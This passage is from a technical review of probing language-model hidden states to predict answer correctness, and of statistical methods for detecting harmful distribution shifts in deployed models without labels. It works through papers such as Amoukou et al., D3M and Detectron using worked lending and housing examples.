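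The main probe predicted whether the final answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checks its work or backtracks, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The probe's advantage was smaller than the 0.05 that Subhnil and colleagues had decided in advance to require before concluding that it used information in the hidden states.

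The probe's probabilities were well calibrated, with expected calibration errors of 0.014 and 0.024. Yet it gave many wrong solutions at least a 50% chance of being right:

| Kind of wrong solution | Missed, smaller model | Missed, larger model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrecoverable from the start | 72% | 80% |
| Became unrecoverable partway | 71% | 81% |
| Recoverable throughout | 49% | 47% |

A well-calibrated probe can miss every error when most solutions are right. If a probe gives each of 1,000 solutions an 80% chance of being right and 200 are wrong, it is perfectly calibrated but misses all 200 at a cut-off of 50%.

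A different cut-off wouldn't change how the probe ranks the kinds of failure. For the larger model, the probe gave a solution that became unrecoverable partway a higher score than one that stayed recoverable in 76% of pairs. A second probe, trained on the shares of successful continuations, did so in only 40%. The two probes used the same hidden states but differed in several details of training, so the ranking depends at least partly on training.

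None of the individual probes found the failing step better than a rule that ignores the activations. Failing steps typically come 70% to 75% of the way through a solution, so the rule picks the step at a fixed fraction of the solution's length. For the smaller model, the rule came within two steps of the failing step 46.9% of the time. Probes trained to find that step averaged 46.3% and did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. Averaging five probes gave a gain of 2.6 percentage points in one training setup and no clear gain in another. For the larger model, the rule reached 50%, while the only type of probe tested reached 43% at best.

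The activations may contain the information despite these results. For about half of the solutions, the state that the researchers recorded for the last step actually came from an earlier step. Their labels are also noisy. If continuations from some point succeed 20% of the time, eight independent attempts will all fail about 17% of the time, which makes the point look unrecoverable.

### When the right answer is still readable

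Researchers can also train a probe to identify the right answer itself. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave small language models prompts that assign one word, such as "apple", to a first key and another, such as "banana", to a second. A long stretch of filler text follows each assignment, and the prompt ends with a question about the first key's value. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B often answered with the wrong word. In those trials, a linear probe on the final layer picked the right word out of about fifty candidates 74% of the time, compared with 2% by chance.

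The 2% baseline is too low. The prompt assigns only two of the fifty words, so a probe that could recognise those two and guessed between them would be right half the time. It could do better by ruling out the word the model was about to output, because the researchers trained and tested it only on trials that the model got wrong. A fairer baseline for the 74% is therefore at least 50%.

Karim and colleagues describe the right answer as encoded but not used, which they define precisely. A probe can't extract more information about the right word than the hidden state contains. If its predictions carry more information about that word than the model's output does, some information must have been lost between the hidden state and the output. But this doesn't show that the model ever selected "apple" as its answer, because the word was in the prompt and the hidden state may have kept it along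 with much else. The model could do the task when the evidence was close to the question. It got none of 400 trials right with 1,024 tokens of filler, but 399 right when the researchers repeated the assignment near the question.

To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change its activations and see whether the output changes. Kirin added a direction associated with right answers to Ouro's hidden states, choosing the direction in seven ways. The outputs changed, but none of the seven methods consistently made the model more accurate. A probe can predict an error from a pattern that accompanies the error but doesn't cause it.

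Campos and colleagues used a more precise intervention. They asked a model whether a program was correct and looked for the part of the hidden state that controls its yes-or-no verdict. If h₁ and h₂ are the hidden states for two programs, the intervention replaces h₁ with

h₁ + RRᵀ(h₂ − h₁)

R is a table of numbers that picks out a small set of directions in the hidden state. The formula replaces the part of h₁ that lies along those directions with the corresponding part of h₂ and leaves the rest unchanged. Training adjusts R until the model, run from the altered state, gives the verdict it gave for the second program. This is stronger evidence than decoding, since the swap changes the output. But Campos and colleagues caution that a swap can also work through pathways the model does not normally use.

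### Do probes transfer?

The swaps had a practical purpose, which was to find a signal that still works on new kinds of programs. Campos and colleagues trained ordinary probes on only the directions in R. The probes predicted whether the model's verdict was right, which is a different question from whether the program is right. (A model that rejects a faulty program gives a correct verdict on an incorrect program.)

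For Qwen3-Coder-30B, these probes had an AUROC 0.11 higher than the model's own probability for its verdict. The advantage was 0.09 when the probes were applied to a new programming language (Python, C++ or Java). They also beat the best method that did not use swaps by 0.04 on average. For a second model, gpt-oss-20b, no method was clearly better than the others. No predictor of correct verdicts transferred reliably between a set of algorithmic puzzles and a set of practical tasks that use software libraries.

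Earlier evidence from other subjects was also modest. Orgad and colleagues (2025), cited by Li and colleagues, found that probes generalised to new datasets only slightly better than a baseline using the model's output scores.

Probes can transfer more easily to a closely related model. Kirin's probes for ranking finished answers worked on two sibling models without retraining, and their accuracy was within 0.028 of that of probes trained on those models. But when Kirin used the same kind of probe to predict which of the model's own answers were right, the AUROC was between 0.35 and 0.48, no better than guessing. That test had only 16 questions, so the exact figures are imprecise. Still, a probe that transfers well between models can fail when its task changes slightly.

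### Using the scores

Most of these experiments use a probe's scores only to rank answers. Li and colleagues, Ashuach and colleagues, and Campos and colleagues all measure AUROC, and Li and colleagues note that they didn't evaluate calibration or thresholds. Kirin used the ranking to decide which answers to accept. Of the 70% ranked safest, 92.6% were right when the ranking came from a probe that read the reasoning up to the final-answer line, compared with 88.4% when it came only from features such as length and token probability. The probe that read just 48 tokens added no measurable improvement to a baseline that included agreement among four finished answers, but it has the advantage of being available earlier.

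*What Am I Missing?* (Luo, Dahan and Zhu, 2026) uses a probe's scores as probabilities while a model is still solving maths problems. At intervals, the model writes several questions about its unfinished solution. The probe uses the hidden states before and after each question to predict how likely the solution is to end correctly. If the lowest prediction is 0.6 or less, the system passes the question with the highest prediction to a "teacher", which is usually the same model. The model then uses the reply to rewrite the current step.

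The probe's Brier scores ranged from 0.157 for a model with 1.7 billion parameters to 0.121 for one with 14 billion. Luo and colleagues consider the probe reasonably well calibrated. But a Brier score depends heavily on how often the answers are right. If 85% are right, giving every answer a 0.85 probability of being right yields a score of 0.85 × 0.15, or about 0.128. Larger models are right more often, so their better Brier scores may come partly from having fewer errors to predict.

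The interventions were as likely to ruin a solution that would have been right as to fix one that would have been wrong. For example, a probe might flag 100 solutions, half of which would have been wrong. If rewriting fixes ten and ruins ten, accuracy stays the same even though the probe found 50 errors. In most tests, accuracy changed by less than the measurement uncertainty. The clearest exception was Olmo-3-7B on competition-level maths problems, where accuracy rose from 91.2% to 97.0% and the model generated about 50% more text.

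## Can the scores show that a deployed model is getting worse?

Suppose a lender values 100 homes a week and usually flags about 15 of them. If it starts to flag 25, its valuation model may be getting worse, and the lender would like to know before the sale prices arrive months later. But the rise could be due to chance, and checking every week makes a false alarm more likely. The flags could also have become more common without any increase in large errors. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives a test that accounts for repeated checks when the model's errors become known. Amoukou and colleagues extended this test to data without labels.

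### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

Suppose the lender tests each week's valuations for a rise in errors, using a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If nothing changes for 52 weeks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. False alarms still build up if the lender tests all the data so far instead of only the latest week's, but more slowly, because successive checks share most of their data. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) notes that guarantees for a fixed sample size don't extend to continuous monitoring.

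Podkopaev and Ramdas show this in a simulation. They generated sequences of up to 1,000 yes-or-no outcomes with a 60% chance of yes, and computed an ordinary lower bound on that chance, designed to be wrong 10% of the time. When they checked the bound once, it was wrong about as often as intended. When they rechecked it as new data arrived, the share of sequences in which it had been wrong at least once quickly rose above 10%.

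One remedy is to divide the 10% false-alarm chance among the checks. If each check gets half the chance of the one before, the tenth gets only about 0.01%. With a slower decline, it gets 0.06%. Both methods make real changes hard to detect because neither accounts for the overlap between one check's data and the next.

### A bound that holds at every check

A *confidence sequence* is a series of bounds, one for each new case. With a 95% confidence sequence, there is a guaranteed 95% chance that all the bounds are correct, so the lender can check as often as it likes. An ordinary 95% bound has that guarantee only at one sample size chosen in advance.

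One way to build a confidence sequence is to bet against a claim. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use this approach to monitor models with labels. Suppose the claim is that at most 20% of valuations have high errors. A gambler starts with $1, and after t cases has

(1 + λ₁(z₁ − 0.2)) × (1 + λ₂(z₂ − 0.2)) × … × (1 + λₜ(zₜ − 0.2))

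Here z is 1 for a high error and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet, which can depend only on earlier cases. If λ is always 1, each high error multiplies the gambler's money by 1.8 and any other case multiplies it by 0.8.

If exactly 20% of cases have high errors, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so the game is fair. The chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 5%. If it were higher, a gambler who stopped at $20 would end up with more than $1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. So if the lender raises an alarm at $20, the chance of ever raising a false one is at most 5%. If 40% of cases have high errors, reaching $20 takes about 30 cases.

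We can turn these bets into a lower bound by running a separate bet against each possible rate. After each case, the bound is the lowest rate that no bet has ruled out.

This bound assumes that the rate stays constant. For data that drift, Podkopaev and Ramdas bound the average rate so far with a different confidence sequence, the conjugate-mixture empirical Bernstein bound.

### The test with labels

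Podkopaev and Ramdas compare two bounds. U is an upper bound on the model's average loss before deployment, computed once from labelled data. Lₜ is a lower bound on its average loss in production so far, taken from a confidence sequence. The test raises an alarm when

Lₜ > U + tolerance

If the average loss has not risen by more than the tolerance and both bounds are correct, Lₜ can't exceed U plus the tolerance. So a false alarm can happen only if at least one bound is wrong. If U has a 5% chance of being wrong and the confidence sequence has a 5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 10%. This limit requires bounded losses and independent cases, but it holds however the data shift.

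The test does not raise an alarm for shifts that do not harm the model. Podkopaev and Ramdas applied it to a network that classifies handwritten digits and altered the images in several ways. Only moving the digit within the image consistently raised the error rate enough for an alarm, although a person would arguably find this the mildest change.

Averaging all the losses so far hides a recent decline behind a long good record. Suppose 10% of the first 1,000 valuations have high errors, and the rate then jumps to 20%. The average takes another 1,000 cases to reach 15%. Timans and colleagues instead test whether the expected loss has exceeded a limit at any single moment. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes a method for detecting the change itself. Its expected delay is shorter when the increase in loss is larger.

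All these methods need the losses of at least some production cases. Labels can arrive late, but the alarm is then late too.

### Replacing the labels with flags

The simplest way to monitor a model without labels is to track the mean estimated error instead of the mean true error. But this *mean test* has no guarantee, because an estimator that was accurate before deployment may not be accurate on new kinds of cases.

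Amoukou and colleagues instead track the share of cases that their estimator flags. With every rate measured as a share of all cases,

high-error rate = flagged high errors + unflagged high errors
≥ flagged high errors
= flag rate − false-flag rate

The lender can compute the flag rate in production without labels, but it needs labels to compute the false-flag rate. Amoukou and colleagues instead use the false-flag rate from the labelled calibration data. This gives a valid lower bound if the running average of the false-flag rate in production never exceeds the rate on the calibration data.

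In the earlier 1,000-case example, the higher threshold gave a flag rate of 0.15 and a false-flag rate of 0.025. If the production flag rate rises to 0.24, the high-error rate must be at least 0.24 − 0.025 = 0.215, as long as false flags have not become more common.

### Two tests of different claims

Amoukou and colleagues propose two tests based on this bound. Ignoring sampling margins, the first raises an alarm when the bound exceeds the calibration data's high-error rate. In the example, the bound is the flag rate minus 0.025 and the high-error rate is 0.20, so the flag rate has to rise from 0.15 to above 0.225.

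The gap of 0.075 is the share of all cases that had high errors but were not flagged. It makes the first test slow to react even with unlimited data. If the estimator keeps flagging 62.5% of high errors and 3.1% of other cases, the high-error rate must rise from 20% to about 33% before the test raises an alarm. With the lower threshold, which flagged 75% of high errors, a rise to about 27% is enough.

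The second test compares the bound with only the flagged high errors, which are 0.125 of the calibration cases. It raises an alarm when the flag rate minus 0.025 exceeds 0.125, or when the flag rate is above 0.15. The false-flag rate cancels out of this comparison, so apart from the sampling margins, the test checks only whether the flag rate has risen. The labels still help to choose the thresholds.

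The second test is more sensitive because it tests a weaker claim, that *flagged* high errors have become more common. This can be true when the total number of high errors has not changed:

| | All high errors | Flagged high errors | False flags | Flag rate | First test | Second test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calibration data | 20% | 12.5% | 2.5% | 15.0% | | |
| Many more high errors | 40% | 25.0% | 1.9% | 26.9% | Alarm | Alarm |
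| Slightly more high errors | 24% | 15.0% | 2.4% | 17.4% | No alarm | Alarm |
| Same total, easier to recognise | 20% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 18.5% | No alarm | Alarm |
| Same total, more false flags | 20% | 12.5% | 3.5% | 16.0% | No alarm | Alarm |

When high errors rise to 24%, the second test correctly raises an alarm, but the first does not. The second test also raises an alarm when the errors only become easier to recognise, as might happen if homes with hidden damp became rarer and thatched cottages became more common. The assumption about false flags holds in this case, so the alarm correctly indicates a rise in flagged high errors but is misleading about the model as a whole. In the last row, the assumption fails by one percentage point, and the second test raises an alarm even though the model is no worse.

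### How often does the assumption hold?

The assumption held in about half of the shifts that Amoukou and colleagues checked, and when it failed, it was often by less than 0.01. They checked it only at the end of each stream, but the guarantee requires it to hold throughout.

They argue that false flags could rise substantially only if the shift specifically targeted cases with low errors and high estimates. But an ordinary shift towards risky cases can also increase false flags. Suppose the lender flags every old-town home, and one in six of these flags is wrong. If old-town homes rise from 15% to 18% of all homes, false flags rise from 2.5% to 3% of all homes, and the assumption fails by 0.005.

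The alarm would still be correct in this example, because high errors have also become more common. Failures of the assumption can cause false alarms only when the shift is harmless, but the reported check combines harmful and harmless shifts, so we can't tell from it how often the assumption fails under harmless shifts.

The size of the failures is also hard to interpret. It is more informative to compare them with the test's sampling margins than with its false-alarm limit of 0.2, because the failures are changes in a rate and the limit is a probability. Amoukou and colleagues compare them with the limit and consider them very small. With 1,000 calibration cases and a 5% error chance, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives calibration margins of about 0.039 each. The second test uses two of these margins, so a 0.01 rise in the rate of false flags is unlikely to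 cause an alarm. With 100,000 calibration cases, the two margins add up to less than 0.008, and the same rise could eventually cause one.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, prove a similar lower bound under a weaker assumption. Unflagged high errors add to the true high-error rate but not to the bound, so they can offset extra false flags. The bound remains valid as long as

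false-flag rate in production ≤ false-flag rate in calibration + unflagged high errors in production

If the lender's flags still miss 7.5% of cases, false flags could rise from 2.5% to 10% before the bound fails. This margin protects the first test but not the second, which leaves the missed errors out of its comparison. Checking either assumption in production requires labels that the lender doesn't have.

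The guarantee also requires a confidence sequence that remains valid when the data drift. In their main text, Amoukou and colleagues name one that doesn't remain valid under drift, according to Podkopaev and Ramdas. The formula in Amoukou and colleagues' appendix is for a changing average, so they may only have used the wrong name.

### Blond men in a stream of photographs

Amoukou and colleagues first illustrated their method on CelebA, using an image classifier that does poorly on men with blond hair. They trained a second network of the same kind to estimate its errors. They drew test images at random for the first 4,990 steps, then created a sudden shift by raising the chance of deliberately choosing a blond man to over 99% within about five steps.

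The estimator had an R-squared of 0.35 on the original data. The mean test detected the shift quickly with true errors, but much later with estimated errors. The lower bound based on flags stayed much closer to the version computed from true errors, and the test using it raised an alarm well before the mean test.

An estimator with a low R-squared tends to return values close to the overall average. For example, if the true average error rises from $20,000 to $60,000, the average estimate might rise only to $30,000. The flag rate can still rise sharply, because every estimate above the threshold counts as one flag, no matter how far above it is.

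This illustration used one stream with an extreme shift. Amoukou and colleagues saw the same pattern in two more image datasets, where they removed 90% of one class from the training data and gradually reintroduced it in production.

### Thousands of simulated shifts

In a larger experiment, Amoukou and colleagues used the four tabular datasets on which they had tested their thresholds. They again removed some kinds of cases from the training data and returned them in production. They repeated each split 50 times, which gave 7,273 shifts. They compared the mean test with the second flag test, with the tolerance set to zero.

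The flag test detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. The mean test detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false, although it detected slightly more shifts than the flag test on one dataset, the national health survey. The estimators' R-squared values were only 0.10 to 0.26.

However, the set of harmful shifts differed between the two methods. A shift counted as harmful for the mean test if that test raised an alarm when run on the true errors. It counted as harmful for the flag test if a test of the high-error rate, also run on the true errors, raised an alarm.

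| | Mean test | Flag test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful shifts, by the method's own definition | 1,218 (17%) | 2,971 (41%) |
| Detection power | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| False share of alarms (FDP) | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Implied false alarms per harmless shift | 9% | 7% |

The last row is calculated from the others. The mean test detected 67% of the 1,218 harmful shifts, or about 816. If these were 59% of all its alarms, it also raised about 567 false alarms, which is 9% of the 6,055 harmless shifts. The same calculation gives 7% for the flag test. These figures are approximate because the reported results are averages across datasets.

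Most of the difference in FDP therefore seems to come from the tests' different definitions of harm. If only 17% of shifts had counted as harmful under the flag test's definition, and its other rates had stayed the same, its FDP would have been about 0.30 instead of 0.11. In one dataset, 57 of the 2,129 shifts counted as harmful for the mean test and 961 for the flag test. Even if the mean test had detected all 57 and raised false alarms on only 5% of the rest, almost two thirds of its alarms would have been false.

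The difference in detection power is also hard to interpret, because one set of harmful shifts may have been easier to detect than the other. The labelled tests could also miss small increases in error. If an unlabelled test correctly raised an alarm for an increase they missed, that alarm was counted as false.

The better definition of harm depends on what the lender needs to know. Suppose 20% of valuations have errors above $60,000, and those errors all double. The average error rises a lot, but the share above $60,000 is still 20%. Even with labels, a test of that share would not detect the change.

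The first flag test had a lower FDP than the second but much lower detection power, and it detected no shifts in the California house-price data.

### Income predictions in other states and years

The third experiment used natural shifts in US census data. For each state and Puerto Rico, Amoukou and colleagues trained a model on 2014 data to predict whether a person's income was above $50,000, and they trained an estimator of that model's errors. They applied each model to the other 50 places in each year from 2014 to 2018. Each stream switched to the new place and year at case 3,300.

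| | Mean test | Flag test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection power | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| False share of alarms (FDP) | 0.19 | 0.019 |
| Average case at detection | 4,945 | 3,727 |

This comparison is better evidence for the flag test, because Amoukou and colleagues state a single definition of harm: the model's error was higher in production than on the calibration data. The flag test detected almost half of the harmful shifts, on average about 430 cases after they began. The mean test detected almost none, so its FDP is calculated from relatively few alarms.

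The flag test still missed more than half of the harmful shifts. Some of the missed shifts may have been unimportant, because with a tolerance of zero, even a tiny increase in error counted as harmful.

Amoukou and colleagues do not report how many shifts were harmful, which makes the FDP of 0.019 less informative. If moving a model to another state almost always increased its error, even random alarms would rarely be false.

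### Tests on models that keep changing

Schirmer and colleagues compared their method with that of Amoukou and colleagues on image classifiers. They studied *test-time adaptation*, in which a deployed model keeps adjusting itself to new inputs without labels. They flagged images on which the classifier's highest probability was low, rather than training an error estimator.

In one experiment, they gradually added noise to ImageNet photographs. When they measured loss by the classifier's squared error, the bound from Amoukou and colleagues led to an alarm only slightly later than their own. When they measured loss by whether each answer was right or wrong, the Amoukou bound was far too low to be useful, and its assumption failed. In a wider comparison, the assumption failed in nearly every practical setting. The test missed a severe shift for three of five adaptation methods and raised a false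 alarm for one method on ordinary images.

These results are weaker evidence about models that do not change. Amoukou and colleagues designed their test for a fixed model, and Schirmer and colleagues had to extend it for most of these comparisons. The weaker assumption behind Schirmer and colleagues' new method held in most of their tests, but failed throughout the stream when they applied a fixed classifier to severely noisy images. Their method adjusts its flagging threshold as the model changes, so the threshold stays the same for a fixed model.

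### Adding a few labels

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, avoid these assumptions by obtaining true labels for a small share of the production cases. In its simplest form, their estimate is

average predicted loss on unlabelled cases + average of (true loss − predicted loss) on labelled cases

They predict each loss by having another model guess the label. The same correction would work with the predictions of a fixed error estimator. For example, suppose the average predicted error is $20,000 for 1,500 unlabelled homes. For 100 homes with known prices, the average predicted error is $19,000 but the average true error is $49,000, which is $30,000 higher. Adding this difference to the $20,000 gives a corrected estimate of $50,000. On average, the correction removes the bias however poor the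 predictions are. Good predictions make the estimate less noisy, so the test can raise an alarm sooner.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a fixed image classifier, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. As they gradually added noise, the average loss passed the allowed limit at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for a test that used only the labelled images. The label-free method of Schirmer and colleagues raised no alarm during the experiment.

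They also monitored a small language model answering questions that became harder from step 200. The error rate passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about step 500 with their method and 530 with labels alone. Using a better model to guess the labels shortened the delay, with the average alarm coming at step 450 for GPT-4.1 and step 509 for a small language model.

In both tests, the alarm relied mainly on the labels, and adding the predictions made it go off only 30 or 40 steps earlier. The labelled cases also have to be a random sample of the incoming ones. If the lender obtained labels only for the homes it had flagged, the correction would not apply to the unflagged homes.

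## How do other monitors without labels compare, and what do they all miss?

A lender waiting for sale prices could track more than the flag rate. Other monitors average the model's confidence, average the predicted errors, or check whether equally good models would give different answers. They rely on different assumptions, but they all fail when the relation between inputs and labels changes but the inputs do not.

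### Averaging the model's confidence

Suppose a model predicts whether homes will sell within 90 days. Its confidence is 0.85 for 80% of homes and 0.60 for the other 20%, so its average confidence is 0.80. If the two groups become equal in size, the average falls to 0.725. A lender that trusts the model's confidence can conclude that accuracy has fallen from 80% to 72.5%, before any of the homes have sold.

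Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, prove that this estimate is unbiased if the model is calibrated on the new data. The proof is short. Let S be the confidence and let C be 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. Calibration means that the chance of C = 1 is s whenever S = s. Averaging both sides over all cases gives

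accuracy = average of S

The method also gives a range for the accuracy of each batch. In a batch of 100 homes with the original mix, the number of right answers has a variance of 80 × 0.85 × 0.15 + 20 × 0.60 × 0.40 = 15, so about 95% of such batches will have between 72 and 88 right answers. A single batch of 100 therefore can't reliably show a fall in accuracy to 72.5%.

Average confidence relies on the probabilities having the right values, and calibration on the old data doesn't guarantee this on new data. The model that gave every home a 0.7 chance of selling was calibrated when half of the homes were flats and half were houses. If only houses come in, its average confidence is still 0.7, but its accuracy is 50%.

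Kivimäki and colleagues found both outcomes in tests on synthetic data, using batches of 500 cases. In one test, the true boundary between the two classes was a curve that logistic regression could not represent. Recalibration reduced that model's calibration error to 0.1% before the shift, but under the largest shift its accuracy fell from 80% to 52%, and the estimates were off by 27 percentage points on average. For XGBoost, which could fit the curve, accuracy fell from 92% to 87%, and the estimates were off by one point.

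### Counting the cases above a cut

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, estimate accuracy by counting cases instead of averaging confidence. As Kivimäki and colleagues describe the method, it sets a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled cases below it equals the model's known error rate. The estimated accuracy on new data is the share of cases above that threshold.

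The count depends only on the order of the confidences, so an overconfident model gives the same estimate as a calibrated one with the same order. The estimate can still be wrong when the order is correct. In the example, 20% of answers are wrong and 20% of homes have the lower confidence, so the cut falls between 0.60 and 0.85. If the lower-confidence homes rise to half of the total, the estimated accuracy falls to 50%, even though the model is right about 60% of those homes and wrong about some of the others.

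The table compares the estimates for this model and for an overconfident one with confidences of 0.95 and 0.80 instead of 0.85 and 0.60. It includes a third method, which subtracts the fall in average confidence from the known accuracy.

| | Before the shift | After the shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True accuracy | 80% | 72.5% |
| Average confidence, calibrated model | 80% | 72.5% |
| Average confidence, overconfident model | 92% | 87.5% |
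| Known accuracy minus the fall in confidence, overconfident model | 80% | 75.5% |
| Share above the cut, either model | 80% | 50% |

Kivimäki and colleagues also found that the cut underestimated accuracy as the shift grew, in simulations where the confidences were calibrated by construction. In their tests on trained and recalibrated models, its average error was 4.9 points with a straight boundary and 12.6 with a curved one, compared with 1.3 and 4.2 for average confidence. Tied confidences probably explain some of the worst results. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, takes a vote among a few similar cases, so many cases have the same confidence and no cut can divide them in the right proportion.

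These results don't settle which method is better. Garg and colleagues had found that the cut beat average confidence, mostly on images, where neural networks are often poorly calibrated. In the newer comparison, no method was best in every case, and two of its four authors work at NannyML, whose monitoring software uses average confidence to estimate accuracy.

### Averaging the predicted losses

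For models that output a number, such as a valuation, NannyML offers *direct loss estimation*. It trains a second model on labelled cases to predict the primary model's loss, then averages the predictions over each new batch. NannyML uses this average to estimate performance, whereas the mean test of Amoukou and colleagues tracks the same quantity in a sequential test.

To estimate the average error, the predicted sizes must be right on average for each kind of case, but they don't have to be accurate for individual cases. The perfect estimator has an R² of only 0.12, yet it gives the right average for a large batch with any mix of quiet and noisy cases, because the chance part of the errors cancels out.

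### Looking for a model that disagrees

Disagreement monitors look for another model that is about as good as the primary model on the old data but gives different answers on the new batch. Two models that both fit the old labels will mostly agree on familiar inputs but can give very different answers on unfamiliar ones. This method doesn't require predicting the size of the errors or ranking them.

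Detectron, which Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan introduced in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2023), trains such a rival for each new batch. This requires the original training data and a new round of training each time. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, avoid both with a method called D3M. Their primary model has a last layer that represents a whole distribution of possible outputs. D3M then works as follows:

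1. It takes a batch of held-out cases from before deployment and draws many alternative sets of answers from the last layer.
2. For each set, it computes the share of cases on which the answers differ from the primary model's, and it keeps the highest share.
3. It repeats this on many held-out batches to find out how high that share usually gets.
4. It does the same for each new batch and raises an alarm if the result is among the highest 10%, say, of the earlier ones.

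For example, if the highest disagreement exceeded 16% in only a tenth of the held-out batches, a new batch that reached 24% would trigger an alarm.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues tested D3M on heart-disease records and tissue images (Camelyon17) from different hospitals, and on a newly collected version of CIFAR-10. The shift was harmful in all three. The table gives the share of batches that caused an alarm.

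| | D3M, 10 cases | Detectron, 10 cases | D3M, 50 cases | Detectron, 50 cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart disease | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| New CIFAR-10 images | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Tissue images | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

D3M detects shifts from very few cases, but its results varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.33 over ten runs on batches of 50 heart-disease cases. The averages include only runs where its false-alarm rate on unshifted data stayed below 10%.

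A monitor that reacted to every shift would also do well on these three datasets, so hospital records are a better test of whether D3M can tell harmful shifts from harmless ones. The researchers trained a model on records from before 2018 to predict whether patients would die within 14 days. The data drifted in later years, but the model hardly got worse. D3M raised few alarms, while measures of the distance between old and new data raised many. In a second test, they trained the model on adults aged 18 to 52 and gradually mixed in patients over 85. Performance fell, and D3M raised alarms more often.

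### When disagreement is harmless

Disagreement shows that the old labels don't determine the answers for the new inputs, but it doesn't show that the primary model's answers are wrong. Suppose that in a lender's records, every home near a station is a flat that sold quickly, and every home elsewhere is a house that sold slowly. The primary model learns that homes near a station sell quickly, and a second model learns that flats do. Both fit the records perfectly, but they disagree about every house in a new batch of houses near a station. If location determines how quickly homes sell, the primary model is right about all of them and the alarm is false. Amoukou and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a perfect classifier whose inputs shift without causing any errors.

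Nguyen, Shui and colleagues offer a proof that disagreement and harm are equivalent under certain conditions, but it shows only that harm implies disagreement. If the true labelling rule is one of the possible rivals and the primary model's error rises, then so does its disagreement with that rule. To prove the converse, they require disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper limit on how much the probability of any event can differ between the old and new inputs, and ε is an error rate. But disagreement between two models is itself such an event, so its probability can rise by at most κ. The condition can therefore be met only if κ and ε are both zero, in which case there is no shift to detect.

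The guarantee of few false alarms has a similar gap. It counts a shift as harmless only if no equally good rival disagrees more than before, which excludes the houses near the station. The hospital results are therefore better evidence that D3M can ignore harmless shifts than the theory is.

### Detectron against the flag test

In an appendix, Amoukou and colleagues compared Detectron with their flag test on batches of increasing size from one dataset, the national health survey. The first 1,300 cases of each stream were unshifted, so a batch of 2,000 seems to include only about 700 shifted cases.

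| Cases in the batch | Detectron's power | Detectron's FDP | Flag test's power | Flag test's FDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 3,000 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| 3,500 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| 8,593 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.04 |

Detectron missed almost no harmful shifts, but about 60% of its alarms were false. Few of the flag test's alarms were false, but it missed between a quarter and three fifths of the harmful shifts.

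Detectron's high power is weak evidence that it monitors well, because an alarm that always rang would have a power of 1. That alarm's FDP would be the share of shifts that were harmless. One of the four datasets in the researchers' earlier experiment had almost the same number of shifts per batch size as this comparison, and 60% of its shifts were harmless by the flag test's definition. If the share was similar here, Detectron did about as well as that alarm would have.

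Its results on smaller batches support the same conclusion. These batches contained no shifted cases, yet Detectron raised alarms on 66% of the batches of 100 and 88% of the batches of 1,000. A test that compares new batches with ordinary held-out ones should rarely raise alarms when nothing has shifted. One possible reason is that the researchers had removed some kinds of cases from the training data. If the unshifted test cases still included those kinds, they would have differed from the training data and could have triggered the alarms. The comparison is good evidence that the flag test was cautious on this dataset, but Detectron may do better on others.

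### Can predicted errors rank whole domains?

Sometimes it is more useful to know where a model works worst than whether it has got worse. Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, trained classifiers on one domain and used a second model to predict which of their answers would be wrong in other domains. They estimated the accuracy in each domain from the share of predicted errors, and used these estimates only to rank the domains.

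They used tweets from 15 American cities, which the classifiers had to label as offensive or not, and Amazon reviews from 15 product categories, which they had to label as positive, neutral or negative. The average rank correlations between estimated and true accuracy were:

| Error predictor | Tweets | Reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.635 | −0.015 |
| LLaMa-3.1-8B | 0.625 | 0.392 |
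| Linear model | 0.126 | 0.346 |

The predictor that worked best on tweets was useless on reviews. Rammouz and colleagues attribute the weaker results on reviews partly to the small differences between product categories, whose true accuracies had a standard deviation of only 1.5 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the cities in the tweet data. With 3,000 reviews per category and an accuracy of about 70%, sampling noise has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, so even a perfect error predictor could not recover the measured order exactly.

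The ranking also depends on whether the predicted errors match the real ones. When the researchers artificially widened the differences between domains, the correlations rose. The correlations were more stable when the researchers added errors to cases where the predictor had already predicted one, which is unsurprising because this makes its predictions more accurate.

### Harmful shifts in tabular foundation models

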